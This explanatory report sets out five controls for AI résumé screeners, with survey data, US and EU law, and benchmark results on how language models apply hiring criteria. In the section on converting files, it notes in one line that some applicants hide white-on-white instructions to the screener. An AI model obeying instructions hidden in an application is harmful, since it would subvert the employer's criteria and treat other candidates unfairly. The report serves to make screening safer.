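# Requirements for a safe AI résumé screener: ranked role criteria, human-only rejection, source-linked extraction and audit records

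## How AI résumé screening works and what the five controls require

An AI résumé screener is software that reads job applications, extracts claims about each candidate's education, work and skills, and compares them with the job's requirements. Employers usually run it inside an applicant tracking system, the database that collects applications and tracks candidates through each stage of hiring. Simple screeners look for fixed keywords. Newer ones use a large language model, a program that learns patterns from large amounts of text and can recognise that "ran the monthly wages for 300 staff" describes payroll work even without the word "payroll". This flexibility also makes errors harder to predict, because the model interprets each application instead of only matching keywords.

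An employer uses a configured system, which consists of the model, its prompts (written instructions), the criteria, the output format, the permissions and the surrounding workflow. In *Can AI Judge You?*, Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026) tested four language models on 210 synthetic résumés for 14 jobs and treat readiness as a property of this whole system. A new prompt or set of permissions can change the behaviour that justified approval, so an employer that approves a model and later rewrites its prompt is running an unapproved system.

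### How many employers use such tools

The most useful figures come from *The State of AI in HR 2026*, a December 2025 survey by SHRM, an American professional body for human resources (HR) staff, of its research panel. It found that 39% of respondents worked in organisations that used AI in HR and 27% in organisations that used it for recruiting, while 54% reported no AI in HR and no plans to introduce it in 2026. Among organisations with at least 5,000 employees, 60% used AI in HR, compared with 33% of those with fewer than 100. Recruiting includes interview scheduling and job advertising as well as résumé parsing, so the share that screens résumés with AI is probably below 27%. The survey's weaknesses are that SHRM asked only HR professionals, did not weight the answers, and gives the sample as 1,908 people in one place and 1,722 in another.

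An earlier survey, SHRM's *AI in HR* (2025), found that 43% of organisations used AI in HR tasks, up from 26% in 2024. The later figure of 39% doesn't necessarily mean that use has fallen, because the two surveys word their descriptions of AI use differently. But it does make the rise from 26% to 43% an unreliable basis for projecting further rapid growth.

Vendors report higher use. Bramwell's *8 in 10 Hiring Managers Say They Use AI* cites a 2026 Resume Genius poll of 1,000 American hiring managers, in which 79% said their companies used AI somewhere in hiring and 35% said it screened or ranked applications. It is unclear whether the 35% refers to all the companies or only those using AI. HR Tech Feed's *1 in 3 Companies Anticipate AI Running Their Entire Hiring Process* cites an August 2025 Resume.org poll of 1,399 American workers, which found that 57% of companies used AI in hiring and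 79% of those used it to review résumés, or about 45% of all the companies. Both firms offer résumé-writing tools and benefit when applicants worry about AI reading their résumés. In Europe, 20.0% of businesses used AI for any purpose in 2025, up from 7.7% in 2021, according to data.europa.eu, the EU's data portal, so the share using it to screen résumés can be no higher than that.

None of these numbers measures how many employers let software reject applicants before a person reads their résumés. Giella (2026), in *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job*, writes that employers' AI agents do this, but gives no figure for how often. The lawsuit against the software vendor Workday has brought the question of liability before American courts. The share of applicants screened by AI may also be well above the share of employers that use it for screening, because large employers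 are the most likely to use AI.

### The example: a payroll clerk for a hospital

In a hypothetical example, a hospital advertises for a payroll clerk and receives 400 applications for 40 interview places. It assigns two recruiters to screen them. At five minutes per application, reading them all would take about 33 hours, or nearly 17 per recruiter.

The hospital sets three required criteria, qualifications without which a candidate is not eligible unless an authorised person waives one:

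- two years of paid payroll work;
- experience of calculating tax and pension deductions;
- experience with any payroll software package.

It adds two preferred criteria, which strengthen an application but whose absence leaves the candidate eligible:

- payroll work for staff on rotating shifts;
- a payroll qualification.

### From the file to the decision

Screening starts by converting a PDF or word-processor document into plain text. The lines of a two-column résumé can get interleaved, so that the dates of a summer job end up beside a payroll job. A scanned page may produce no text. The conversion also keeps text that a human reader would never notice, such as white type on a white page, and some applicants use this to hide instructions to the screener.

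The model extracts claims about employers, job titles, dates and skills from the text. A small rewording at this step can do harm. One applicant to the hospital "supported the payroll team during a change of software", and the extracted claim reads "payroll experience, two years". A recruiter who sees only the claim cannot tell that the applicant may have been installing computers.

The system then compares the claims with a list of criteria. If the employer has not written one, the software may derive it from the job advertisement. UNU Campus Computing Centre's *AI-Assisted CV Screening* describes a research prototype at the United Nations University, which does not use it for real hiring. In one setting, the prototype took skills only from the advertisement's qualifications section. In a deeper setting, it also took them from the responsibilities section, and a skill that was only nice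 to have could become mandatory. Suppose the hospital's advertisement mentions that the clerk "will help to prepare the annual audit". The deeper setting could turn audit experience into a fourth required criterion, and applicants who meet all three real criteria would then fail one that nobody at the hospital had set.

Next comes the output, which takes one of four forms:

- Shortlist-or-reject: a single recommendation on whether the candidate should go forward.
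- Score: a number for overall suitability, for instance from 1 to 5 or from 0 to 100.
- Criterion labels: a separate finding of present, absent or unclear on each criterion.
- Ranking: an order among two or more candidates, from strongest to weakest.

A score can hide whether an applicant meets every required criterion. If each of the hospital's five criteria is worth 20 points, an applicant who meets the three required criteria and neither preferred one gets 60. An applicant who meets every criterion except the required experience calculating deductions gets 80. The ineligible applicant scores higher than the eligible one even though the arithmetic is correct. Rankings have a different weakness. Roy and colleagues found that the order in which a model received the résumés could change which one it placed first.

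UNU Campus Computing Centre uses a language model to identify which skills are present and ordinary program code to calculate the score, because language models can return wrong calculations with great confidence. This prevents arithmetic errors but not mistakes in identifying skills, which still affect the score.

Who decides depends less on the form of the output than on what happens after it. Roy and colleagues point out that a person may have to approve a shortlist recommendation, while criterion labels, which seem less decisive, may feed a rule that selects candidates automatically. The first step after the output is routing, which means sending an application to a queue for a person to handle, without deciding its outcome. The hospital might use one queue for applicants with three "present" labels on the required criteria, a second for those with any "unclear", and a third for those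 with any "absent". If the recruiters fill all 40 places from the first queue and never open the other two, they have rejected everyone in those two queues. A rejection is any act or omission that ends a candidate's chance at the job, so leaving an application unopened counts even though no one decided against the person.

Finally, a recruiter decides whether to invite the candidate, decline them, or ask for a waiver. This human review can still miss the machine's errors. A tired recruiter might see "absent" beside payroll software and decline the candidate, even though the second page of the résumé names the package. Psychologists call this automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other available evidence contradicts it.

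### The five controls

Each control below is a yes-or-no question that an outsider could answer by examining the system and its records. A single exception makes the answer no. For example, if the hospital will not interview 360 applicants and a recruiter opened only 359 of their applications, the hospital fails the second control.

| Control | Yes-or-no question | Step it guards |
| --- | --- | --- |
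| Written and ranked criteria | Did the employer write down the required and preferred criteria for this role family, in order of importance, before screening began, and does the system apply only those? | Comparing claims with criteria; combining the findings into an output |
| No rejection without a person | Does every rejection trace back to an identified person who opened that application and decided on it? | Routing and final decision |
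| Visible source line | Does the recruiter see, beside every extracted claim, the exact passage of the application from which it came? | Extracting claims |
| Record of overrides | Does the audit record show every override, with the person, the date and the reason? | Final decision |
| Named owner | Does one identified person answer for the system, with the authority and the means to disable it? | Every step |

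A role family is a group of jobs similar enough to share one set of written screening criteria. The hospital might put its payroll clerks and accounts clerks in one family. An override is a person's departure from what the system found or recommended, such as inviting an applicant it marked down or declining one it recommended. The audit record is the stored history that lets someone else reconstruct what the system found, what people did and which rules applied.

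That record has to distinguish waiving a criterion from falsely changing a label. Suppose a recruiter wants to interview an applicant with ten years of payroll work, all of it on paper ledgers. An authorised person can waive the payroll software criterion, and the applicant advances while the label for payroll software stays at "absent". If the recruiter instead changes the label to "present", the applicant also advances, but the record is now false. Roy and colleagues separate the two because a later reviewer could not otherwise tell whether a qualification, a permitted exception or an error produced the outcome.

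No control in the table is dedicated to the reading step. Source lines let the recruiter see when a passage is garbled, but not when one is missing, because a scanned page that yielded no text produces no claims and therefore no source lines. Only a person who opens the original file will catch the missing text, which is one reason the second control requires a person to open the application and not just click "decline".

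The five controls draw on practice, research and law, but they are not a certified standard, and meeting all five does not by itself satisfy an employer's legal duties. An example from practice is the United Nations University prototype, which shows a human decision-maker the matched and missing skills. Roy and colleagues conclude that human reviewers need access to the source evidence, a defined verification task and the authority to act on discrepancies. They also say that nobody has yet established whether separate records of evidence, exceptions and decisions help reviewers catch more errors, so the case for the third and fourth controls rests partly on reasoning that field evidence does not yet support.

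A National Law Review survey of new US state rules finds that legal coverage mostly depends on the technology's output and how much a human contributes to the decision. Connecticut's act, in force since 1 October 2026, applies where the technology is a "substantial factor" in a decision. Colorado's act applies from 1 January 2027 where the technology "materially influences" a decision. California's privacy regulations on automated decisions take effect the same day, but cover only technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. An employer with a thorough human review may therefore be covered in one state but not in another.

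The EU's AI Act classes recruitment systems as high-risk. Its third annex, reproduced in *AI Act Documents*, covers systems intended "to analyse and filter job applications, and to evaluate candidates". Their duties include risk assessment, logging, documentation and human oversight. The European Commission now says these duties apply from 2 December 2027, after an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them. Keeping a person in the process does not by itself stop a screener from being high-risk. McCann FitzGerald's *Employment Spotlight* reads the Commission's draft guidelines as saying so directly, and DLA Piper's *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI* gives the practical test as whether the output heavily influences which candidates advance. The Commission gives the example of a system that ranks candidates for use by caseworkers at an employment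 agency, which is high-risk and cannot use the Act's exceptions for such things as narrow procedural tasks. A hospital in the EU whose recruiters made every rejection themselves, but worked from the screener's labels, would most likely still be running a high-risk system.

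## Written and ranked criteria for each role family

The first control is a written, ranked list of criteria, completed before screening begins. A job advertisement is a poor substitute because its writer is also trying to attract applicants and tends to mix qualifications with duties and praise for the employer.

### What makes a criterion usable

A usable criterion relates to a task of the job, is observable in an application, and specifies the evidence that would satisfy it. "Strong communicator" meets none of these requirements. It covers tasks as different as explaining a pension deduction to a nurse and writing a press release. A résumé can't show how well someone communicates, but any applicant can type the phrase, so a screener that looks for it mostly identifies applicants who thought to include it. The phrase also doesn't specify what counts as evidence, so two recruiters could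 disagree about whether a debating prize satisfies it.

If the hospital wants a clerk who can explain payslips, it could write "has answered employees' questions about their pay as part of a job", and accept as evidence any work entry that describes handling pay queries. This criterion passes but is narrower than what the hospital wants, because an applicant may have answered pay queries for years and been rude to the people asking. The hospital will have to find that out at the interview.

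The statement of evidence also has to deal with doubtful applications. For the hospital's three required criteria, it might look like this:

| Required criterion | Present | Unclear | Absent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two years of paid payroll work | Dated jobs with payroll duties that add up to at least 24 months | Payroll duties without dates, or a title such as "finance assistant" without duties | Dated payroll work that adds up to less than 24 months, or no job that could have included payroll |
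| Calculating tax and pension deductions | The applicant describes calculating or checking them | "Processed payroll", with no further detail | Only payroll tasks that involve no deductions, such as filing payslips |
| Any payroll software package | A named package, or a description of using one | Payroll work with no mention of tools | The applicant did all payroll work on paper |

The "unclear" column matters most, because résumés leave so much out. Someone who ran payroll for 300 people in 2024 almost certainly used software, even if the résumé doesn't mention it. Without a written rule for missing information, the model has to guess what the employer would have wanted.

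The hospital still has to decide whether two years at half the usual hours count as two years or one. A volunteer treasurer who ran a charity's payroll fails the first criterion because of the word "paid", so the hospital should consider whether the job requires the experience to have been paid.

When software reads the criteria, small differences in wording can change which applicants qualify. UNU Campus Computing Centre's *Exploring AI-Assisted CV Screening*, the documentation for the United Nations University prototype, explains how the program interprets lists of skills. "Payroll software such as Sage, Xero and ADP" would mean that any one package is enough, while "payroll software including Sage, Xero and ADP" would mean that an applicant needs all three. A hospital that wrote "including" without considering this rule would lose most of its applicants. The prototype displays each of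 these thresholds on a screen where a reviewer can correct it, and the documentation recommends doing so before every batch.

### Job analysis and role families

Criteria should come from a job analysis, a systematic study of what people in a job do and what they need in order to do it. For the payroll clerk, the hospital could proceed as follows:

1. Ask the current clerks and their supervisor to list their tasks, and watch them through one monthly pay run.
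2. Rate each task by how often it comes up and how much damage a mistake would do.
3. Name the knowledge or skill that each important task needs.
4. Separate what a clerk needs on the first day from what the hospital can teach.
5. Set aside whatever a résumé can't show, and leave it for a test or an interview.

The fourth step probably shortens the list the most. If new clerks learn the hospital's software in a week, the hospital shouldn't require experience with a payroll package. It could list that experience as preferred or drop it. A criterion should be required only if the employer would turn away an otherwise excellent applicant for lacking it.

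The UNU Campus Computing Centre's prototype separates required criteria from preferred ones, which it labels "desirable". Only required criteria decide whether the program marks a candidate as qualified. Ordinary program code, rather than the language model, assembles the list of desirable items and discards any that the model invents. If the same experience requirement appears as both desirable and a minimum, the code drops the minimum so that the duplicate can't exclude anyone.

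An employer should do this analysis once for each role family, because the useful evidence differs too much between jobs for a single list. UNU Campus Computing Centre suggests looking at publications for researchers, code repositories for technical staff, and team size and budget responsibility for managers. A company-wide list that had to fit surgeons, cooks and payroll clerks would contain little except general requirements such as a degree.

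If every vacancy gets a new list, a manager who already has someone in mind can write the list to fit that person. The hospital also uses each list only once, so nobody learns whether it selects good clerks. With one list per role family, the hospital can still add a criterion for a single vacancy, such as a language that staff at one site speak, as long as it does so before anyone opens an application.

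As a rough test, two jobs belong in the same family if the same required criteria, in the same order, would be right for both. The job analysis would probably separate the hospital's payroll clerks from its accounts clerks, although both work with figures and ledgers. Accounts clerks pay suppliers and don't calculate tax and pension deductions, so the hospital's second required criterion would exclude good applicants over a task they would never do. Payroll clerks at the hospital's two sites do the same work and belong in one family.

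### Ranking is not weighting

Ranking the criteria by importance doesn't by itself determine which applicant comes first. Suppose, for simplicity, that the hospital compares two eligible applicants on only three criteria and rates each applicant from 0 to 2 on each criterion. In order of importance, the criteria are payroll experience beyond the required two years, reconciliation (checking that the payroll total matches the bank payments and the accounts), and a payroll certificate.

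| Applicant | Payroll experience | Reconciliation | Certificate | Total with weights 3, 2, 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 + 4 + 2 = 9 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 0 | 6 + 2 + 0 = 8 |

Under strict priority, the hospital compares the two candidates on the first criterion and looks at the second only if they tie. B has more payroll experience, so B comes first. If the criteria are instead given weights of 3, 2 and 1, A comes first by 9 to 8.

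The weights can also reverse the result. Weights of 5, 2 and 1 keep the same order of importance, but they give A 11 points and B 12. With weights *w*₁, *w*₂ and *w*₃, A beats B only if *w*₂ + 2*w*₃ is greater than *w*₁. If a hospital has written only "experience first, then reconciliation, then the certificate", it hasn't decided between A and B, and whoever configures the software will decide for it. The ranked list is incomplete until the hospital also writes down the rule for combining the ratings.

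Strict priority is easy to explain, but a one-step difference on the first criterion outweighs any differences on the others, so a single wrong rating can decide the outcome. Weights let a strength make up for a weakness, but the employer has to justify the numbers, and it is hard to explain why experience should count three times as much as a certificate rather than five. Neither rule suits the required criteria, so the hospital should check those before it combines the rest.

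The UNU Campus Computing Centre prototype offers both kinds of rule, and they can disagree. At its more detailed settings, the overall score gives 40% to required skills, 35% to how well past work matches the job's responsibilities, 20% to education and experience, and 5% to "cultural fit". A separate "Shortlist order" button sorts by qualified status first, then by the share of desirable items met, and only then by overall score. Take two qualified candidates, one with a score of 80 and no desirable items, the other with a score of 70 and half of them. The first leads by score and the second leads under the button. (Cultural fit would also struggle to pass the test for a usable criterion, since it names no task and no evidence.)

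The combining rule also has to cover ties, which are common when there are few preferred criteria. Suppose 90 of the hospital's applicants meet all three required criteria. If 25 of them also meet both preferred criteria and 30 more meet only the higher-ranked one, the 25 get interviews and the 30 compete for the remaining 15 places. The prototype leaves tied candidates in their order before sorting, which for a saved run is alphabetical by file name. The documentation warns users not to treat that order as meaningful, but a recruiter who fills the places from the top of the list will still be selecting by file name. To break ties, the hospital could name a further criterion in advance or draw lots.

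### Why the list has to come before the applications

People may change their idea of what a job requires after seeing who has applied. Eric Uhlmann and Geoffrey Cohen tested this in three experiments published in 2005. In the first, participants assessed applicants for police chief. Some applicants were "streetwise" and others had more formal education, and the researchers varied whether a man or a woman had each set of credentials. Participants treated whichever credentials the man had as more important for the job. They didn't rate him as tougher or better educated than a woman with the same description.

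The second experiment used a job that participants associated with women, professor of women's studies, and the shift favoured women. In the third, participants committed to criteria before they learned the applicants' gender, and the discrimination disappeared. Under the first control, an employer must make nearly the same commitment.

The evidence is weaker than it looked in 2005, however. The original samples were small. In 2020, a team that included Uhlmann published a much larger replication, using materials from the first police-chief experiment and a 2007 follow-up. This time, male evaluators slightly favoured the woman, by 0.128 standard deviations, and female evaluators showed almost no preference. Of the 194 scientists who forecast the result, 184 had expected the men to discriminate against women. The applicant's gender had no overall effect on the criteria, though participants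 who considered themselves especially objective shifted theirs in favour of women.

So an employer can't assume that shifting criteria will favour men, or that most people shift them. But the replication repeated the first experiment and not the third, so it didn't test whether committing to criteria early helps.

An experiment from 2019 tested commitment directly, though not in hiring. Participants read about studies comparing home care with day care for children. Those who hadn't committed to a standard rejected the research method whose results contradicted their beliefs. This effect went away when the researcher first asked participants which method they considered more valid. The control relies on the same mechanism. A contest in which researchers compared many ways of reducing discrimination also provides some support. The most effective ones mostly gave people concrete strategies for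 attending to the relevant criteria, although very similar strategies sometimes had different effects.

*Designing Gender Equity* (Mocanu, 2024) examines a reform that reduced discretion in Brazilian public-sector hiring. Limiting discretion within existing selection methods, or adding new impartial ones, cut the gender gap in hiring by a third. Eliminating subjective methods such as interviews didn't help. These results suggest that structure can matter in practice, but the reform covered much more than written criteria, and the study didn't test ranked lists for résumé screening.

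Screening software makes the problem more likely. In the UNU Campus Computing Centre prototype, a recruiter can edit the instructions and re-evaluate every candidate in seconds, or tick different criteria and watch the ranking change. A hospital recruiter, for example, might recognise one applicant as a former colleague who has a payroll qualification but has never worked with rotating shifts. If she moves the qualification above shift work, the colleague might rise from 52nd place to 31st. She may sincerely believe she has corrected the criteria, and the software will have applied the new ones accurately. Without such software, re-ranking 400 applicants would have taken her days. The prototype's documentation tells users not to add requirements during screening that aren't in the job description, but it leaves them free to re-rank the existing ones.

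### Job-relatedness in US law

American discrimination law gives employers another reason to tie each criterion to a task. In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), a North Carolina power company required new applicants for its better-paid departments to have a high school diploma and pass two general aptitude tests. In the 1960 census, 34% of white men in the state had finished high school, compared with 12% of Black men. The company hadn't studied whether the requirements predicted performance before adopting them, and employees who had never met them were doing the same jobs satisfactorily. The Supreme Court held that if a requirement disproportionately excludes Black applicants and the employer can't show that it relates to job performance, it is unlawful even if the employer didn't intend to discriminate.

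In 1991, Congress wrote a version of this rule into Title VII, the main federal law on employment discrimination. Under the statute, the applicant must first show that a particular practice causes adverse impact, a markedly lower selection rate for one legally protected group than for another. The employer must then show that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. If the employer succeeds, the applicant can still win by pointing to a less harmful alternative that the employer refuses to adopt.

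The hospital would bring a job analysis to the second stage. It could defend "calculating tax and pension deductions" by producing the task list and the clerks' ratings. It would have more trouble defending a payroll software criterion if its own notes showed that new clerks learn the package in a week. Written criteria carry some legal risk because they give a claimant something definite to attack. But without them, an employer would have to reconstruct, months later, which criteria its recruiters and model had used, and then defend those.

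The future of this doctrine is uncertain. An April 2025 executive order told federal agencies to give low priority to cases based on adverse impact, but it didn't change the statute, and applicants can still sue. In a 2009 case about firefighters' promotions, Justice Antonin Scalia had also suggested that the adverse-impact provisions conflict with the constitutional guarantee of equal protection, according to *Ricci v DeStefano* (2011), an article on the case.

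### When the software writes the list

Even after all this work, an employer can lose control of the criteria if the screener derives its own from the advertisement and turns a duty into a requirement. The prototype's second, deeper parsing level can do this. UNU Campus Computing Centre gives the example of an advertisement that lists Python, a programming language, under qualifications and deploying software with Kubernetes, a tool for running programs across many computers, under responsibilities. The first level treats only Python as a required skill, while the second also includes Kubernetes.

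A candidate who knows Python but not Kubernetes then loses half the marks for required skills, if the two count equally. Required skills make up 40% of the overall score, so the total falls by 20 points. The score for matching the job's responsibilities already takes Kubernetes into account at both levels, so the second level penalises the same gap twice.

UNU Campus Computing Centre calls this "a deliberate trade-off, not an oversight", and its reasoning has some merit, since whoever takes the job will have to perform its duties, whichever section of the advertisement mentions them. But the employer may expect to teach some of those duties. A manager who describes the responsibilities in more detail also makes the screening stricter without meaning to. The centre doesn't report how many candidates' results changed between the two levels. Its finding is best read as a demonstration of how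 the program works, and other products may process advertisements differently.

Other settings also affect who qualifies. The prototype's simplest evaluation level checks only minimum education and experience. The next adds critical skills, and the most detailed adds how recently the candidate used them. The same applicant could therefore be qualified for the same advertisement at one level and unqualified at another. The hospital should give the screener its own written list, check how the software has interpreted each line, and record the settings along with the list.

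### Unusual careers and employment gaps

Fixed criteria can exclude people who would do the job well but took an unexpected career path. In a survey for *Hidden Workers* (Fuller, Raman and colleagues, 2021), a report by Harvard Business School and the consulting firm Accenture, 88% of employers agreed that their hiring process filtered out qualified high-skilled candidates because they didn't match the exact criteria in the job description. According to Accenture's *Hidden Worker Report*, the research covered more than 8,000 workers and 2,250 executives in the US, the UK and Germany, and put the number of "hidden workers" in the US at more than 27 million.

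That total includes part-time workers who want more hours and people who have stopped looking for work, so it doesn't measure how many people software rejected. The evidence that employers gain by hiring hidden workers also has limits. *Hidden Workers* (2021), a summary by the law firm Lewis Silkin, repeats the claim that companies which purposefully hire them are 36% less likely to face talent and skills shortages. The companies reported this themselves, and firms that recruit this way may differ from others in many ways. The 88% figure is harder to dismiss, because the employers were criticising their own process.

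The survey predates screeners built on large language models, which solve part of the problem because they don't depend on exact keywords. But they can't correct a bad criterion. If the hospital demands two years of payroll work when 18 months would do, a more accurate screener will more reliably exclude applicants with experience between those two lengths.

Written criteria can also discriminate by themselves, most clearly when they count employment gaps against applicants. Accenture's *The looming crisis of hidden workers* lists people with disabilities, caregivers and the long-term unemployed among those whom hiring practices hold back. At its two most detailed levels, the UNU Campus Computing Centre prototype instructs the model to flag gaps of more than six months and an average stay of less than 18 months per job. A payroll clerk's work doesn't depend on having been employed without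 a break. Putting a rule against gaps in writing ensures that it is applied to every applicant, and the rule is likely to harm women more than men because women take more time out of work to care for children.

Recency is a harder case. At its most detailed level, the prototype multiplies the score for a skill by 0.8 if the candidate last used it three to five years ago, and by 0.5 if they last used it more than five years ago. Other things being equal, an applicant with eight years of payroll work who left six years ago to look after a parent would get the same score for required skills as a current clerk with only half of those skills. The prototype can remove the penalty if the applicant's questionnaire answers show that they currently use the skill, but a full-time carer isn't using payroll skills.

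The hospital has a real concern, because tax rates and pension rules change. It could write the criterion as "knows the current year's tax and pension rules" and accept either recent work or a recent course as evidence. The carer could then meet the criterion by taking a course, since she can't go back and fill the gap.

An equivalent is an alternative way to meet a criterion, such as a course in place of recent work, that the employer lists in advance. For two years of paid payroll work, the hospital might accept three years of bookkeeping that included a monthly payroll, or two years as a military pay clerk. Equivalents answer much of the objection about unusual careers, but only for careers the employer anticipated. UNU Campus Computing Centre gives the example of a job that requires either a high school diploma and six years' experience or a bachelor's degree and four years' experience.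 A candidate with more than ten years' experience but no diploma would still fail, and could pass only through a waiver.

Criteria need review dates because they can become outdated. The hospital could review the payroll family's criteria every 12 months, or sooner if it changes its software or the tax rules change substantially. Reviewers would check which criterion excluded the most people, whether clerks hired through an equivalent or a waiver did the job well, and whether the tasks are still the same. They would learn slowly, because a family that hires three clerks a year produces little evidence.

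A review is only useful if the hospital can tell which criteria it applied to whom, so each version of the list needs a number. The number should change whenever the hospital changes the wording, the equivalents, the order, the combining rule or the software settings, since any of these can affect who gets an interview. In the prototype, edits to the requirements affect later evaluations but not those already completed. Suppose the hospital has screened 250 of its 400 applicants when it realises that payroll software shouldn't be a required criterion. If it corrects the list and carries on, the first 250 will have faced a requirement that the last 150 didn't.

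It should issue version 2 and screen all 400 applications again. Because the recruiters have already seen 250 of them, someone who hasn't seen any should approve the change.

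## How well language models apply the criteria

A written list of criteria only helps if the system applies it as written. An employer can check this by changing one thing in an application and running it again. A change to a relevant qualification must change the output. For example, if the hospital deletes every mention of payroll software from a résumé, the label for that criterion should no longer be "present". The output must stay the same if only the name, the wording or the order of the résumés changes.

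A system can pass a test for bias and fail one for accuracy, or the reverse. A program that gave every applicant 70 out of 100 would treat all names alike but wouldn't separate qualified applicants from unqualified ones. A program that detected every missing qualification might still favour whichever résumé it read first.

### Picking the stronger of two résumés

*Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Castleman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) quantifies these two tests. Their names come from psychometrics, the study of how to measure human abilities. Criterion validity is a model's response to relevant changes, and discriminant validity is its indifference to irrelevant ones.

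The researchers took 186 job descriptions in 25 categories from Greenhouse, a recruiting software company, and used a language model to split each into required and preferred qualifications. For each job, they generated a base résumé that met exactly the required qualifications. They removed one, two or three of these to create a weaker candidate, and added one, two or three preferred qualifications to create a stronger one. The right choice is known in advance because the stronger candidate in each pair has all the weaker one's qualifications and at least one more. For the second test, they reworded a résumé without changing its qualifications and gave the two versions different signals of race and gender. The screener could pick one of the two candidates or abstain.

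$$\text{Criterion validity} = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{(c^+,\,c^-)\in S}\mathbb{1}\left[P(c^+,c^-)=c^+\right]$$

$$\text{Discriminant validity} = \frac{1}{|E|}\sum_{(c_A,\,c_B)\in E}\mathbb{1}\left[P(c_A,c_B)=\bot\right]$$

The first formula gives the share of unequal pairs in which the screener picked the stronger candidate, and the second gives the share of equal pairs in which it abstained. *S* is the set of unequal pairs, *E* is the set of equal pairs, and *P* is the screener's answer, with ⊥ meaning that it abstained. In each unequal pair, *c*⁺ is the stronger candidate and *c*⁻ is the weaker. The symbol 𝟙 equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise.

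The table shows criterion validity on résumés that Claude Sonnet 4 wrote. Scores on résumés that Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote were the same or up to 16 points higher. The last column covers both sets.

| Model | One qualification apart | Two apart | Three apart | Share of errors that were abstentions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.87 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 93% |
| GPT-5 | 0.83 | 0.93 | 0.98 | 90% |
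| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.82 | 0.94 | 0.98 | 94% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.74 | 0.93 | 0.96 | 88% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.73 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 84% |
| DeepSeek 3.1 | 0.66 | 0.84 | 0.91 | 94% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.64 | 0.74 | 0.73 | 35% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.50 | 0.74 | 0.86 | 93% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.44 | 0.66 | 0.76 | 94% |

These models date from 2024 and 2025. Larger and newer ones did better, so the figures probably understate what the best models of late 2026 can do. An employer whose vendor uses a small or old model to save money may get results closer to the worst in the table.

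The drop in the first column matters most because employers usually have to choose between similar candidates when filling interview places. In the earlier example of a tie, a single preferred criterion separated the hospital's 25 strongest applicants from the 30 who competed for the remaining places.

Most of the errors are fairly benign, though, because the model abstains instead of picking the weaker candidate. GPT-5 failed to pick the stronger candidate in 17 of every 100 pairs that differed by one qualification. Nine in ten of its errors overall were abstentions. If the same share holds for these pairs, it abstained in about 15 and picked the weaker candidate in about two. An abstention takes a recruiter a few minutes to resolve if the workflow sends both résumés to a person. If the software instead breaks the tie by file name, the stronger candidate can lose without anyone noticing.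 Llama 3.1 8B is the exception, because about two-thirds of its errors were picks of the weaker candidate.

The two measures need to be read together, because a screener that always abstained would score 1 for discriminant validity and 0 for criterion validity. Llama 3.3 70B leaned towards abstaining on software engineering jobs, where it scored 0.96 for discriminant validity but only 0.72 for criterion validity. Llama 3.1 8B erred in the other direction, recognising equal candidates as equal only 18% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 scored between 0.95 and 0.99 on the same jobs. Across all jobs, most models scored below 0.9 when the résumés included demographic signals, and they generally did worse when an award or membership stated the candidate's group than when only a name suggested it. Some of the models' explanations described two candidates as equally qualified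 but then cited "better formatting", although the formatting was much the same.

Criterion validity fell by 0.09 on average when Castleman and colleagues edited real, anonymised résumés that people had posted on Reddit. The design also covers only pairs in which one candidate has every qualification the other has. It has no right answer for pairs like the hospital's applicants A and B, who are each stronger on a different criterion. Most real choices are of that kind, and the employer has to settle them with its rule for combining criteria.

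### Six forms of output

Castleman and colleagues tested only comparisons between two résumés. Roy and colleagues built their résumés the same way but compared six forms of output: a shortlist-or-reject decision, a rating from 1 to 5, a score from 0 to 100, criterion labels, a choice between two résumés and a ranking of four. For each of 14 jobs, they started with a résumé that met exactly the required qualifications. They made seven weaker versions by removing every possible combination of three chosen requirements, and seven stronger ones by adding combinations of three preferred qualifications. They ran each of the resulting 210 résumés 20 times through four open-weight models.

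The researchers also asked 15 people with experience in the relevant fields whether the edits made the résumés better or worse as intended. The experts said they did in 79.6% of 186 judgments, even though the forms highlighted the edited text. If a model misses a difference that experts also don't see, the miss may not matter to an employer.

The next table shows the share of the 14 jobs in which the average output fell after one requirement was removed, and then after all three were removed.

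| Model | Shortlist or reject | Rating from 1 to 5 | Score from 0 to 100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MiniMax-M3 | 7%, then 36% | 64%, then 71% | 86%, then 93% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 50%, then 86% | 93%, then 100% | 79%, then 100% |
| Nemotron-3-Ultra | 0%, then 14% | 43%, then 71% | 79%, then 100% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 71%, then 79% | 79%, then 93% | 100%, then 100% |

The 0–100 score is the most sensitive form almost everywhere, partly because a scale with 101 steps can register a much smaller change than one with two. A fall from 72 to 71 counts as a success in the table, though it might not change anyone's chance of an interview.

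For a mid-level backend engineer role (a programmer who works on servers and databases), MiniMax-M3's scores changed with the qualifications on the résumé, but its shortlist decisions did not. The base résumé scored 72.0 on average. Removing all three required qualifications lowered the average to 59.5, and adding three preferred qualifications to the base raised it to 81.2. The model shortlisted every version every time, including the one without the required qualifications.

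Setting its own pass mark would not reliably fix this for an employer, because the appropriate mark depends on the model. Roy and colleagues found that the cut-off that best reproduced each model's own shortlist decisions was 53 for MiniMax-M3, 56 for Nemotron-3-Ultra, and 73 for both DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-OSS-120B. An applicant with a score of 60 would pass with the first two models and fail with the others, so a vendor that switches models without changing the pass mark can change who gets an interview. These cut-offs also reproduce the models' wrong decisions. For example, the engineer without the three requirements still passes MiniMax-M3's mark of 53.

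A model's overall score also weights the requirements in ways the employer didn't choose. Removing database experience from the engineer's résumé lowered the score by about 20 points with GPT-OSS-120B and about 4 with DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Removing automated testing, another requirement, raised DeepSeek-V4-Pro's fitted score by 2 points. In 39 of 56 combinations of job and model, the three requirements had measurably different effects on the score. If a hospital ranked its criteria but sorted applicants by a model's overall score, the model's weights would replace the hospital's ranking.

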